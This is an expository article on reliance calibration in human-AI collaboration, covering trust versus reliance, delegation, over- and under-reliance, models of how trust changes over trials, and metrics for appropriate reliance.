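# Reliance calibration in human-AI collaboration: how explanations shape when people delegate tasks to an AI

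## What it means to rely on an AI to the right degree

Reliance calibration means getting people to hand a task to an artificial intelligence (AI) when that improves the result, and to keep the task when it does not. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) gave online workers a simple version of this choice. Each worker saw sixty images, one at a time, each with five distorted characters like those websites use to block automated programs. For each image, the worker first clicked "AI" or "Yourself". Clicking "Yourself" opened an empty text box. If the worker clicked "AI", the program filled in its own reading, which the worker could see but not edit.

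The AI was trained on only two of the four image styles in the set, and it reads those two far better than the others. Overall, it gets about half the images right. A worker who always clicks "AI" therefore submits about thirty wrong answers, while a worker who never clicks it gets no help with the images the AI reads easily. The best strategy is to decide image by image whether to delegate, which requires some idea of how well the AI can read the current one.

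### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the act of letting an AI's output or action determine the result, and an observer can see and count such acts. It differs from trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking people about it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

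Researchers define trust in different ways. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advisers, describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See had argued against treating trust as an intention. In the psychological framework they followed, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

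How much people say they trust automation is, on average, only weakly related to how much they depend on it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged published correlations between trust ratings and actual dependence. The mean was 0.15, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so trust ratings accounted for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six participants. The average may therefore hide settings in which trust matters a lot, but trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do.

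### Delegation, adoption and consultation

People can rely on an AI at two moments. In delegation, a person hands over the task, usually before seeing the AI's answer. In adoption, the person accepts the answer after seeing it.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, distinguished delegation from adoption in a quiz tournament where human teams played alongside AI teammates. On some questions, an AI could buzz in and answer for the team unless the team had muted it beforehand, so leaving it unmuted was delegation. On other questions, the team saw the AI's suggestion before giving the final answer, and using that suggestion was adoption. People can inspect an answer before adopting it, but when they delegate they have to rely on their beliefs about the AI. In one game, an AI teammate buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and the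 team immediately asked to mute it. If the AI had only suggested that answer, the players could have rejected it.

In consultation, a person asks an AI for ideas or information but keeps the decision, as when a traveller asks for itinerary suggestions and discards most of them. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) contrast consultation with delegation, but they use "delegation" broadly to include accepting an answer already on the screen. The narrower sense, which excludes this, suits the study of cues better because people have different information before and after an answer appears.

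Delegation has greater consequences when the AI is an agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, stress that handing a whole task to an agent differs from taking advice, since the agent may also plan and act on the person's behalf. They imagine a user, Maya, who happily approves a cheaper flight and a drafted reply to her landlord but hesitates when the agent offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication. In their survey of 289 US adults, many respondents wanted a middle option in which the AI would do much of the work and a human would keep oversight or the final say. Under this arrangement, the person delegates the work and then decides whether to adopt the result.

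### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is relying on an AI where doing so makes the result worse. A trademark dispute in New York is one example. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* against a company whose lawyer had repeatedly filed papers with false citations. The company lost without a ruling on the merits of its defence. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. In October the court also awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the errors.

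The damage came from not checking the citations, and the penalty was severe because the lawyer persisted after several warnings. Failla did not object to the use of AI for legal research and writing.

Under-reliance is not relying on an AI when doing so would improve the result. It is harder to observe because the answers people ignore are not recorded. Breast screening at a Stockholm hospital comes close to showing it. An AI program and radiologists read the mammograms (breast X-rays) of about 55,000 women, and a panel of radiologists then discussed the flagged cases and decided whom to call back for more tests. Iversen (2025), in *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases*, reported that the panel was less likely to recall a woman whom only the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reported a preference for human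 opinion of up to three to one, even where the AI detected more cancers.

The AI was clearly right about some of the mammograms that only it flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a 55-year-old woman with an invasive cancer and a lymph node metastasis whom neither radiologist had flagged. The panel recalled her, and dismissing the AI's flag would have delayed her diagnosis. The researchers caution that mammograms flagged only by the AI may contain fainter signs, so a low recall rate need not come from mistrust. The case is better evidence of the harm under-reliance can cause than of how often radiologists under-rely on the AI.

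For advice that a person has already seen, Raees and Papangelis more simply define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers still disagree on the exact standard for good reliance.

### Origins in human factors research

The vocabulary of reliance predates today's AI. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and its first examples were autopilots, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which are more likely when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault occurs once in a thousand checks and a detector gives a false alarm on 1% of the normal ones, operators will hear roughly ten false alarms for every true one, and many will stop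 listening.

Lee and See called trust "calibrated" when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Their review opened with an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit of using them.

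Two more terms come from the same review. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. Specificity is the degree to which that trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. A worker in the image task who believes that the AI is right half the time is correct about the AI overall, but can't tell from that whether to rely on it for a given image. Reliance is calibrated only if it matches what the AI can do on the task at hand.

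### Comparing the AI with oneself

To decide whether to rely on an AI, a person has to compare it with the alternative, which is usually doing the task alone. Under the classic rule, a person delegates when their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in themselves. An early source is Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, in which the trust and self-confidence of operators of a simulated pasteurization plant together tracked their choice between automatic and manual control. Later work often replaces trust with the person's estimate of the AI's accuracy, which makes the comparison cleaner because both sides are then probabilities of getting the same task right.

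The rule predicts that a person will delegate when their estimate of the AI's chance of success (*b*) is higher than their estimate of their own (*s*, their self-confidence). If only correctness matters, they should delegate when the AI's actual chance of success (*p*) is higher than their own actual chance (*q*).

If an AI reads a certain style of image correctly 80% of the time and a worker does so 70% of the time, the worker should delegate those images. But a worker who has seen the AI fail badly a few times may estimate its accuracy at 60% and keep the images, which results in ten fewer correct readings per hundred. Another worker correctly estimates the AI's accuracy at 80% but overestimates their own at 90%, so they also keep the images, with the same loss. A confidence figure or explanation that concerns only the AI would not correct the second worker's mistake, which is about their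 own accuracy.

The opposite error, overestimating the AI, can do more harm. Suppose the AI reads another style correctly only 40% of the time, while the worker is still right 70% of the time. If the worker believes the AI is right 75% of the time, they delegate and get 30 fewer readings right in every hundred.

Many misjudgements do no harm. A worker who thinks the AI has a 95% chance of success when the true figure is 80% still makes the right choice under the first style if they rate their own chance at 70%. An error matters only when it reverses the order of the two estimates, so workers need the most precise estimates when they and the AI are about equally good.

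The rule treats a mistake by the AI and a mistake by the person as equally bad, and it ignores the time that delegation saves. It also ignores the effort of engaging automation, which Lee and See noted can outweigh the benefits, and how fulfilling people find an activity. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. Someone may therefore write their own wedding speech, knowing that an AI would write a better one, without misjudging anything.

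### Kinds of cue

Fukuchi and Yamada use the term "reliance calibration cue" for information that helps a person assess what an AI can do. An explanation is a cue that gives the reasons for an answer or describes where the AI tends to succeed and fail. A bare confidence figure is a cue but not an explanation. A cue helps a person decide whether to delegate only if a designer can show it before the person sees the AI's answer.

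| Cue | Example | Possible before the answer appears? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure | 0.89 for one distorted image, 0.09 for another | Yes |
| Highlighted features | A box around a suspicious spot on a mammogram | Seldom, since the highlight often gives the answer away |
| Similar cases | Earlier images in the same style, each marked as read correctly or incorrectly by the AI | Yes, if the designer selects them by likeness to the task and not to the answer |
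| Written reasons | A short derivation of the answer to a quiz question | Seldom, since the reasons usually contain the answer |
| Statement of known weaknesses | "This AI often fails on questions about music and spatial reasoning" | Yes, even before the task arrives |
| Warning | "The AI will probably misread this image" | Yes |

The two confidence figures come from the image task, where the AI read the first image correctly and the second incorrectly. The AI has to work out its answer before it can produce a confidence figure, but the interface shows only the figure. That figure can be misleading. In the quiz tournament, when asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87% confidence.

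The written reasons beside the wrong answer were more useful than its score. The only error was in the arithmetic, so a player who followed the steps could find it. But that player had already seen the answer, "carbon", and was deciding whether to adopt it, not whether to delegate the question. Highlighting has a similar limit. In *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, a prototype program draws a coloured box on the mammogram and attaches a score. The box is in effect the program's finding, so a radiologist who looks at it has already seen the result and is no longer deciding whether to delegate the reading.

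A designer can sometimes rewrite an explanation to leave out the AI's answer. For example, "A line crosses the third character, and this AI often misreads crossed characters" explains a likely failure without revealing what the AI read, so a worker could use it before deciding whether to delegate. Explanations that include the answer can also affect later delegation. A player who has noticed bad arithmetic in one AI's explanation may well mute that AI before the next question that involves numbers.

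## Reliance as a process that runs from one trial to the next

Reliance runs in a loop over a series of tasks. A person starts each trial (one task, from seeing it to its result) with a belief about how well the AI performs. They see the task, perhaps with a cue, and decide whether to delegate it. Afterwards they may learn whether the AI was right, or would have been. They carry their revised belief into the next trial. For example, a worker who has just watched the AI misread an image may hesitate to delegate the next one.

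Fukuchi and Yamada formalized this sequence for their image task. Their record of each trial includes the image, the cue the program could have shown, the cue it did show (or a blank), the worker's choice, the correct reading, the submitted reading and the AI's success probability. Their model uses earlier trials to predict the worker's next choice, because they expected a failure to affect reliance on similar images more than on different ones. The worker sees only part of that history, because someone who clicks "Yourself" never finds out what the AI would have read.

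### What a single choice leaves out

An experiment that shows a cue and records one choice can measure only the cue's effect on that choice. Suppose the cue is a warning that the AI will probably misread an image, and the worker keeps the image instead of delegating it. They do not see the AI fail, so they miss a chance to learn which images it misreads. If they had delegated anyway, the warning might have led them to see the failure as a known weakness rather than proof of a bad AI. If the program later stops giving warnings, the worker has to choose using whatever they have learned by then. A warning can therefore improve the immediate choice without making the worker better at choosing alone.

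Several researchers developed this view. Lee and Moray modelled trust at one moment as a function of trust at the previous moment, the operator's performance and any recent failures. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, credit Lee and See with later describing trust calibration as a closed loop. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned that idea into a quantitative model in which earlier decisions can alter later events and decisions.

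In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) complained that most research still took a "snapshot" of trust, usually with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Two people can give the same rating at that point even if one has been gaining trust and the other losing it.

### A rule for revising beliefs

The simplest account of the loop has the person counting. Before the first trial, they behave as if they remembered *n* past cases, in a share *b*₀ of which the AI was right. They then add each new result to the tally. After *c* further successes and *f* further failures, their belief is

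*b* = (*n* × *b*₀ + *c*) / (*n* + *c* + *f*)

Statisticians call this Beta-Bernoulli updating. A Bernoulli result is either a success or a failure, and the Beta distribution describes how unsure the person is about the AI's true success rate. The number *n* measures how firmly they hold their starting belief. Each result moves the belief by the gap between the result (1 or 0) and the current belief, divided by the number of cases counted so far, including the new one. Early results therefore move it most.

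Researchers can estimate *n* with two hypothetical questions. Biswas and colleagues did this in an experiment with 240 people and three kinds of task. Before each kind of task, participants said what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were correct and if it were wrong. Under the rule, the gap between the two replies is 1/(*n* + 1), so replies of 64% and 55% indicate a belief that carries the weight of about ten cases. Many people's replies did not yield a usable figure. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, used estimated weights for 440 of the 720 combinations of person and task and a fixed weight of ten for another 216.

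The rule describes ideal learning, and people on average revise their beliefs only about half as far as it prescribes. It also treats all failures the same. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), however, 75 people did 40 trials of a memory test with an automated aid, and their trust in the aid fell more after it failed if their own final answer was also wrong.

Guo and Yang changed the rule so that a success and a failure can carry different weights, which they estimated for each person. They tested it on 39 people who had rated their trust after each of 100 trials with simulated drones. Its predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than those of the earlier models they tried. Unequal weights can keep trust from ever matching how often the AI is right. In one of their illustrations, a failure weighs 50 and a success 20. With those weights, trust in an AI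 that is right 80% of the time would settle at about 0.62 instead of 0.80, however many trials followed.

### When no correcting evidence arrives

Even a person who follows the original rule perfectly can end up permanently under-relying on the AI. Suppose they believe the AI is right 60% of the time, as strongly as if they had seen it succeed six times and fail four times. They estimate their own chance of success at 58%, so they delegate. The AI's true success rate is 80%, but it gets the first task wrong.

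| What the person has seen | Successes counted | Failures counted | Belief about the AI | Choice at self-confidence 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 4 | 0.600 | Delegate |
| One failure | 6 | 5 | 0.545 | Keep the task |
| One failure, then one success | 7 | 5 | 0.583 | Delegate |

After the failure, the belief is 6/11, or about 0.545, which is below 0.58, so the person stops delegating. A single success would be enough for them to delegate again, and the AI has an 80% chance of one on the next task. But if they can see the AI's result only after delegating, they won't see any later successes, and their belief stays at 0.545 for the rest of the series. If they judge their own ability correctly, they get on average 22 fewer correct results per hundred tasks than they would by delegating.

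With these beliefs, anyone whose starting belief weighs fewer than 29 cases will stop delegating after a failure on the first trial, so the example holds for weights other than ten. Later failures can also make people stop. With a weight of ten, about 32% of people in this position will eventually see a run of results that makes them stop for good, most of them on the first trial. The other 68% will keep delegating, although they started with the same belief and work with the same AI.

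Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, argue that people need new evidence to recalibrate but cannot get it without first changing what they do. They addressed this with a program that detects the problem from a person's choices and prompts them to reconsider.

Over-reliance is easier to correct, at least in principle. The worker described earlier, who put the AI's accuracy at 75% when it was 40% and their own at 70%, delegates and so keeps receiving evidence about the AI. If their belief also has the weight of ten cases, one failure lowers it to 0.68, below their self-confidence, and the AI has a 60% chance of failing on the first image. If the AI gets the first few right, the worker keeps delegating and soon sees it fail.

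That only works if the person can check the results and does so. The lawyer in the *Flycatcher* case could have collected the evidence but did not. People sometimes have the evidence in front of them and still do not act on it. In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada, participants searched for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection dropped from 90% to 50% accuracy in bad weather. Each automatic result appeared beside a picture of the road for three seconds, and an indicator showed the system's reliability throughout. Participants who over-relied on the system and received no extra prompt did not change their behaviour.

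Delegating can also hide people's own ability from them, since they no longer see how they would have done. It may also change that ability. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) describes a second loop, in which people who delegate a lot early on lose skill and so delegate more, while those who delegate little keep improving and delegate less. A boundary separates the two groups, and a more capable AI shifts it so that more people end up with low skill. The data accompanying the method for estimating this boundary are synthetic, so the loop is still a prediction.

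There is some behavioural evidence for the trap of missing feedback. In *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2021), 40 people watched clouds of moving dots and judged whether most went left or right. After each judgement, they could ask for an AI's advice and change their answer. The AI was right 81% of the time and the participants' first judgements 69% of the time, but participants could learn how good the AI was only by asking. Over 240 trials they asked less and less often, and some stopped asking after a few trials.

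Kumar and colleagues then simulated such people with two tallies, one for the person and one for the AI, and updated the AI's tally only on trials with advice. The simulated person compares optimistic estimates, each near the top of the range its tally allows, and subtracts a small amount for the effort of asking. Optimism raises the estimate more for the less familiar option, which should protect against giving up too soon. Even so, one simulated person got bad advice on the first trial and never asked again. All the simulated people began with the same beliefs, so they differed only because of the results they happened to see.

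However, the starting belief about the AI was extremely weak, with only a fifth of the weight of one observed case. A single failure lowers it from 0.50 to 0.08, far more than in the example above. The simulation also reproduces only the general pattern of the real choices. Some participants may have stopped asking because it wasn't worth the effort, a possibility the model also allows for.

The simulation suggests missing feedback as another explanation for algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which named the effect, attributed it to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues got similar behaviour without assuming any prejudice against machines. But missing feedback can't explain why Dietvorst and colleagues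 found aversion even among people who had watched the algorithm outperform a human forecaster.

Whether the trap can arise depends on the feedback people get. Biswas and colleagues showed the AI's answer and the correct one after every trial, no matter who had answered, so participants who stopped delegating could still see the AI do well. Such experiments are good for studying how people learn, but they probably understate how long under-reliance lasts in products where people see the AI's work only when they ask for it.

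### How an explanation could break the trap

In the worked example, the person took the failure as evidence against the AI in general. An explanation could tie the failure to a particular kind of image. Suppose a line crosses one of the characters in a fifth of the images, and the AI reads 40% of those correctly and 90% of the rest, or 80% overall. After the first failure, the program displays a message that the AI misread the image because of the crossing line, and that such lines often cause misreadings.

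If the worker accepts the explanation, they can track the AI's accuracy separately for crossed and uncrossed images. Their estimate of its success rate on crossed images falls to 0.545, so they do those themselves. This is the right choice, since they succeed 58% of the time and the AI 40%. Their estimate for uncrossed images stays at 0.60, so they keep delegating those. After the AI gets nine of the next ten right, the estimate rises to 0.75. The worker learns from these results that the AI is good at uncrossed images, and they see the results because the explanation kept them delegating.

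The explanation helps only if it is true. If the AI reads only 40% of all images correctly and every failure comes with its own excuse, the worker may never count any of them against the AI in general. A false explanation would then prolong over-reliance through the same mechanism. A designer could also break the trap without explaining anything, by showing the AI's answer after the person has finished the task. In the example, one visible success would be enough. This takes little work when the AI is reading images, but much more when it would have to carry out a long task just to show that it could.

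### A model of trust that changes between trials

The tally doesn't account for stakes or differences between people. Li, Lu and Yin included both in a hidden Markov model in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (AAAI 2023). The model assumes that a person is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe, here levels of trust, and that the state affects what they do.

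The model has three parts. The initial trust part gives the probability that a person starts in each state, based on the first task and on the person's background, such as age, education and familiarity with AI. The trust dynamics part gives the probability of moving from the current state to any other. This probability depends on the new task and the last feedback. The feedback takes one of four forms, depending on whether the person accepted the AI's recommendation and whether the recommendation was right. The decision part gives the probability that the person accepts the next recommendation, given their state, the task and the last feedback.

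The three parts are P(*z*₁ | *x*₁, *o*), P(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁) and P(accept | *z*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁), where *z* is the trust state, *o* is the person's background, *x* is the task and its stakes, and *e* is feedback. To predict someone's next choice, the researchers find the sequence of states that best fits the choices so far, take the most likely next state and use it to find the more likely decision.

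Li and colleagues fitted the model to choices from 245 online workers. Each worker saw 20 profiles with details such as age, occupation and weekly hours, along with an AI's recommendation, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right on 15 of the 20. Workers gained 10 points for each correct answer. For each wrong answer, one group lost 5 points and the other lost 20. A model with three trust states fitted the choices best. The researchers labelled the states low, medium and high according to how often people in each accepted the AI's recommendation.

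Li and colleagues tested the model on people whose data they had left out of the fitting. It predicted individual choices better than three standard machine-learning methods, a model in which people weigh costs and benefits, and an older model with a fixed formula for trust. The older model sometimes did as well at predicting the share of the whole group that relied on the AI at each task. Removing the last feedback from either the trust dynamics or the decision part of the model worsened the predictions more than removing the task did, so the last result seems to affect the next choice directly as well as through trust.

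The fitted model also predicts that someone with high trust is about 15 percentage points less likely to drop to a lower trust level after accepting a correct recommendation than after accepting a wrong one. It predicts that higher stakes make people 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points more likely to stay at the same trust level.

For a person with low trust, learning that a rejected recommendation was correct raised the estimated chance of moving up to a higher level of trust by about 12 points, compared with learning that it was wrong. A person in the trap never gets this evidence. At medium trust, however, the same news made a move up less likely.

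These participants always saw the AI's recommendation and found out whether it was right, so the data concern adoption and the trap could not occur. They also did not give their own answer first, so anyone who simply agreed with the AI counts as having relied on it. Li and colleagues note that their model may not apply to settings without immediate feedback, and they suggest adding confidence figures and explanations to it. Fukuchi and Yamada's model of reliance, from the same year, does include past and present cues.

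Later work has questioned whether one hidden quantity is enough. Biswas and colleagues used beliefs that people reported after every trial, and separated whether a report changes from how much it changes. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis from December 2025, found that trust and reliance are related but develop differently over time. This is a problem for any model that derives reliance from trust, but a smaller one for a model in which feedback directly affects the decision.

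### A model built on memory

Lebiere and colleagues' model has no separate quantity for trust. They built it in ACT-R, a long-established computer simulation of human memory and decision-making. In the model, a person stores each experience as a memory of the cues they saw, the choice they made and the outcome. On a new trial, they recall similar experiences, blend the outcomes into an expectation and choose the option that looks best. They then store the new experience.

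A memory's weight depends on its activation. Each time an experience occurs, it leaves a trace whose strength is inversely proportional to the square root of the time since. Activation is the logarithm of the summed traces plus random noise, so frequent and recent experiences weigh most. The model then adjusts activation for how closely the remembered cues match the present ones. An explanation or warning can therefore affect later trials, because it becomes part of the memory and influences which situations bring that memory back.

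Participants had to find a red circle in an aerial image. On each trial, they chose between an automated assistant, which pointed to a location immediately but was right only 70% of the time, and a human "commander", who was always right but took five seconds. Before choosing, they saw how old the assistant's data were, how many sensors had detected the target, or both. The assistant failed if the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor, so participants needed both cues to be certain whether it would be right. The model chose the option with the shorter expected search time, and after each block of trials Lebiere and colleagues recorded the model's general estimate of the assistant's reliability.

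| Cue shown | People's average rating of reliability | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Number of sensors | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Both, as text | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Both, as a graphic | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The estimates are close, and Lebiere and colleagues left all the model's settings at their standard values. But they had developed the model on these same 16 participants, and the ratings fall within a narrow band, so matching them is not a demanding test. The model's choices are more informative. With one cue, about 48% of its choices of the commander fell on trials where the assistant would have failed, compared with 81% with both cues.

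Lebiere and colleagues then used the model to predict what would happen if the cues changed partway through. A simulated person who had practiced with both cues did better after losing one than a simulated person who had only ever had the remaining cue. When only the number of sensors was left, about 74% of commander choices fell on the right trials, compared with 49% without the earlier practice. In simulation, at least, a cue can keep helping after a designer removes it. Practice with one cue hurt performance at first when the second arrived, because the simulated person kept choosing the assistant too often on trials where it would fail.

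The timing of failures also mattered. The researchers added failures that lowered the assistant's reliability from 70% to about 63%. When they spread these failures over the whole series and showed only the age of the data, the share of commander choices rose from 28% to 40%. When they packed the failures into the first third, it rose to 49%. Packing them into the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out, so the larger rise was due to the failures coming early rather than close together. Lebiere and colleagues write that the model's estimates of the assistant's reliability also fell, but their table lists slightly higher estimates than before, so the choices are the firmer result.

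This sensitivity to early failures resembles the trap, but memory, unlike the tally, allows a person to escape it. Suppose a person saw the assistant succeed ten trials ago and fail one trial ago. With time measured in trials, the memory trace of the failure is about three times as strong as that of the success. After ninety more trials without using the assistant, the two traces are almost equally strong. Noise in recall will then occasionally lead the person to choose the assistant again, which provides new evidence. Under this model, people would tend to leave the trap eventually, though perhaps after many lost trials.

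Dong, Fang and colleagues, in *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-automation Teaming*, have since applied the same kind of memory model to dispatchers who work with automated decision support. The predictions about removed cues and early failures come from simulated people, and Lebiere and colleagues present them as hypotheses for later experiments. The findings of *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* are broadly consistent with this account. In its experiments, some first experiences anchored people's behaviour and led to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance, and people became more tolerant of the AI's errors as they grew used to it.

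## How calibrated reliance is measured

Researchers use two main standards to judge whether reliance is calibrated. Under matching, a person's reliance rate (the probability that they assign a given task to the AI) should equal the probability that the AI succeeds at it. Under comparing, the earlier standard, a person should delegate whenever the AI is more likely than they are to be right. The two standards can require different behaviour, and the scores that studies report can also conflict, even when they are calculated from the same choices.

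### Matching and comparing

Fukuchi and Yamada use matching, which compares the reliance rate *r* with the AI's success probability *p*. Their program for deciding when to show a cue is designed to keep the gap |*r* − *p*| small. If the AI is right 70% of the time, someone who delegates 70% of tasks has a gap of zero, and someone who delegates all of them has a gap of 0.3.

Suppose that this person is right only 50% of the time when working alone, and that nothing about a task shows whether the AI will succeed. If *q* is the person's own chance of success, the expected share of correct results is

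accuracy = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

Suppose an AI is right on 70% of tasks and a person working alone is right on 50%. If the person matches their delegation rate to the AI's accuracy, by delegating 70% of tasks, their combined accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64, compared with 0.70 if they always delegate. Accuracy is lower with matching because, in every hundred tasks, the person keeps thirty and gets fifteen of them right, where the AI would have got twenty-one.

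If a person delegates a share *r* of tasks to an AI at random, overall accuracy changes linearly with *r*. The best rate is therefore 1 if the AI is more accurate and 0 if the person is. For example, suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 90%. Delegating 70% of tasks, to match the AI's accuracy, would give an overall accuracy of 76%, while delegating none would give 90%.

Decision theory provides a basis for comparing how likely the human and the model are to be right on each case. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses programs that assign each case to a model or a human. If all errors are equally bad, the best program gives the human only the cases that the human is more likely than the model to get right.

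Matching trust to the AI's capabilities is a sound standard for beliefs, as in Lee and See's notion of calibrated trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines appropriate trust in the same way, and *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) describes Okamura and Yamada's test for over-trust as comparing the person's estimate of the AI's success probability with the true value. But someone who correctly believes that the AI is right 70% of the time should delegate every task, not 70% of them, if they would get only half right on their own.

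The two measures give mostly the same results when the AI is nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail. In Fukuchi and Yamada's image task, the AI's estimated success probabilities clustered near 0% and 100%, so matching the delegation rate to those probabilities meant delegating almost always or almost never. Comparing the AI's chance of success with the worker's own would usually lead to the same choices, except for workers who read the easy images even better than the AI.

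Comparing the person with the AI requires an estimate of the person's ability, but that estimate is often missing. For this reason, *Who Should I Trust* (2023) criticizes cues that concern only the AI.

A program that assigns tasks can also assign them badly when the human has information the program lacks. Suppose a model reads 80% of a set of scans correctly. A doctor reads 95% correctly for the half of patients she knows well and 55% for the rest. A program that can't distinguish the two groups has only her 75% average to go on, so it gives every scan to the model. Giving her the patients she knows would raise accuracy from 80% to 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that such a program reaches the best possible result only if it can identify the cases where the human is better. A program with enough information to identify those cases may leave the human with little to contribute.

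### Two ratios for adoption

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ratios for studies in which people answer a question, see the AI's answer and then give a final answer. The paper uses them to test explanations, but they apply to any kind of cue.

Relative AI reliance is the share of correct AI answers that a person adopts after getting the question wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that a person rejects after getting the question right:

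relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right) / (first answer wrong, AI right)

relative self-reliance = (first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right) / (first answer right, AI wrong)

For example, suppose a person answers a hundred yes-or-no questions and never changes an answer that the AI shares.

| First answer | AI's answer | Questions | Person adopts the AI's answer | Person keeps their own |
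|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Right | Right | 40 | – | – |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | – | – |

Relative AI reliance is 15/30, or 0.50, and relative self-reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. The person started with 60 correct answers and finished with 70, the same number as the AI.

A perfect score is 1 on both ratios. Someone who adopts the AI's answer in a random half of the disagreements would score about 0.5 on both. The two ratios add up to about 1 for anyone who can't tell right AI answers from wrong ones. Here the ratios add up to 1.25, so this person has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

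Both ratios leave out the fifty questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because researchers can't infer anything about reliance from a final answer that the person would have given anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore need the person's first answer, which makes the ratios better suited to adoption than to delegation. Someone who clicks "AI" in the image task never reads the image, so there is no first answer to compare. Requiring one would make them do the work that delegation was supposed to save, and they might then decide differently.

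Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, also object that each ratio uses only part of the data and is therefore less precise. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, each participant judged sixteen hotel reviews. The AI was right on eight, and people's first answers were right about 55% of the time, so each ratio depended on roughly four reviews per person. Averages over a hundred people can still be informative, but one person's ratio is not very informative.

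### Relying too much or on the wrong answers

People can lose accuracy by adopting too many or too few AI answers, or by adopting the wrong ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these losses. They argue that researchers usually combine them by grading each choice on whether the AI turned out to be right. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the person is right 50% of the time, and no information distinguishes the good AI answers from the bad, the best strategy is to adopt them all. The usual method would still count 30% of those choices as over-reliance.

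Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. They then compare the person's score with three others:

- The baseline is the better of always choosing the AI's answer and always choosing one's own.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers on each question.
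- The constrained benchmark is the score of the same ideal decision-maker, who must now choose the AI's answer exactly as often as the real person did.

The reliance loss is the difference between the two benchmarks, and it comes from choosing the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the difference between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score, and it comes from choosing the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the unconstrained benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that a perfect choice between the two answers could add.

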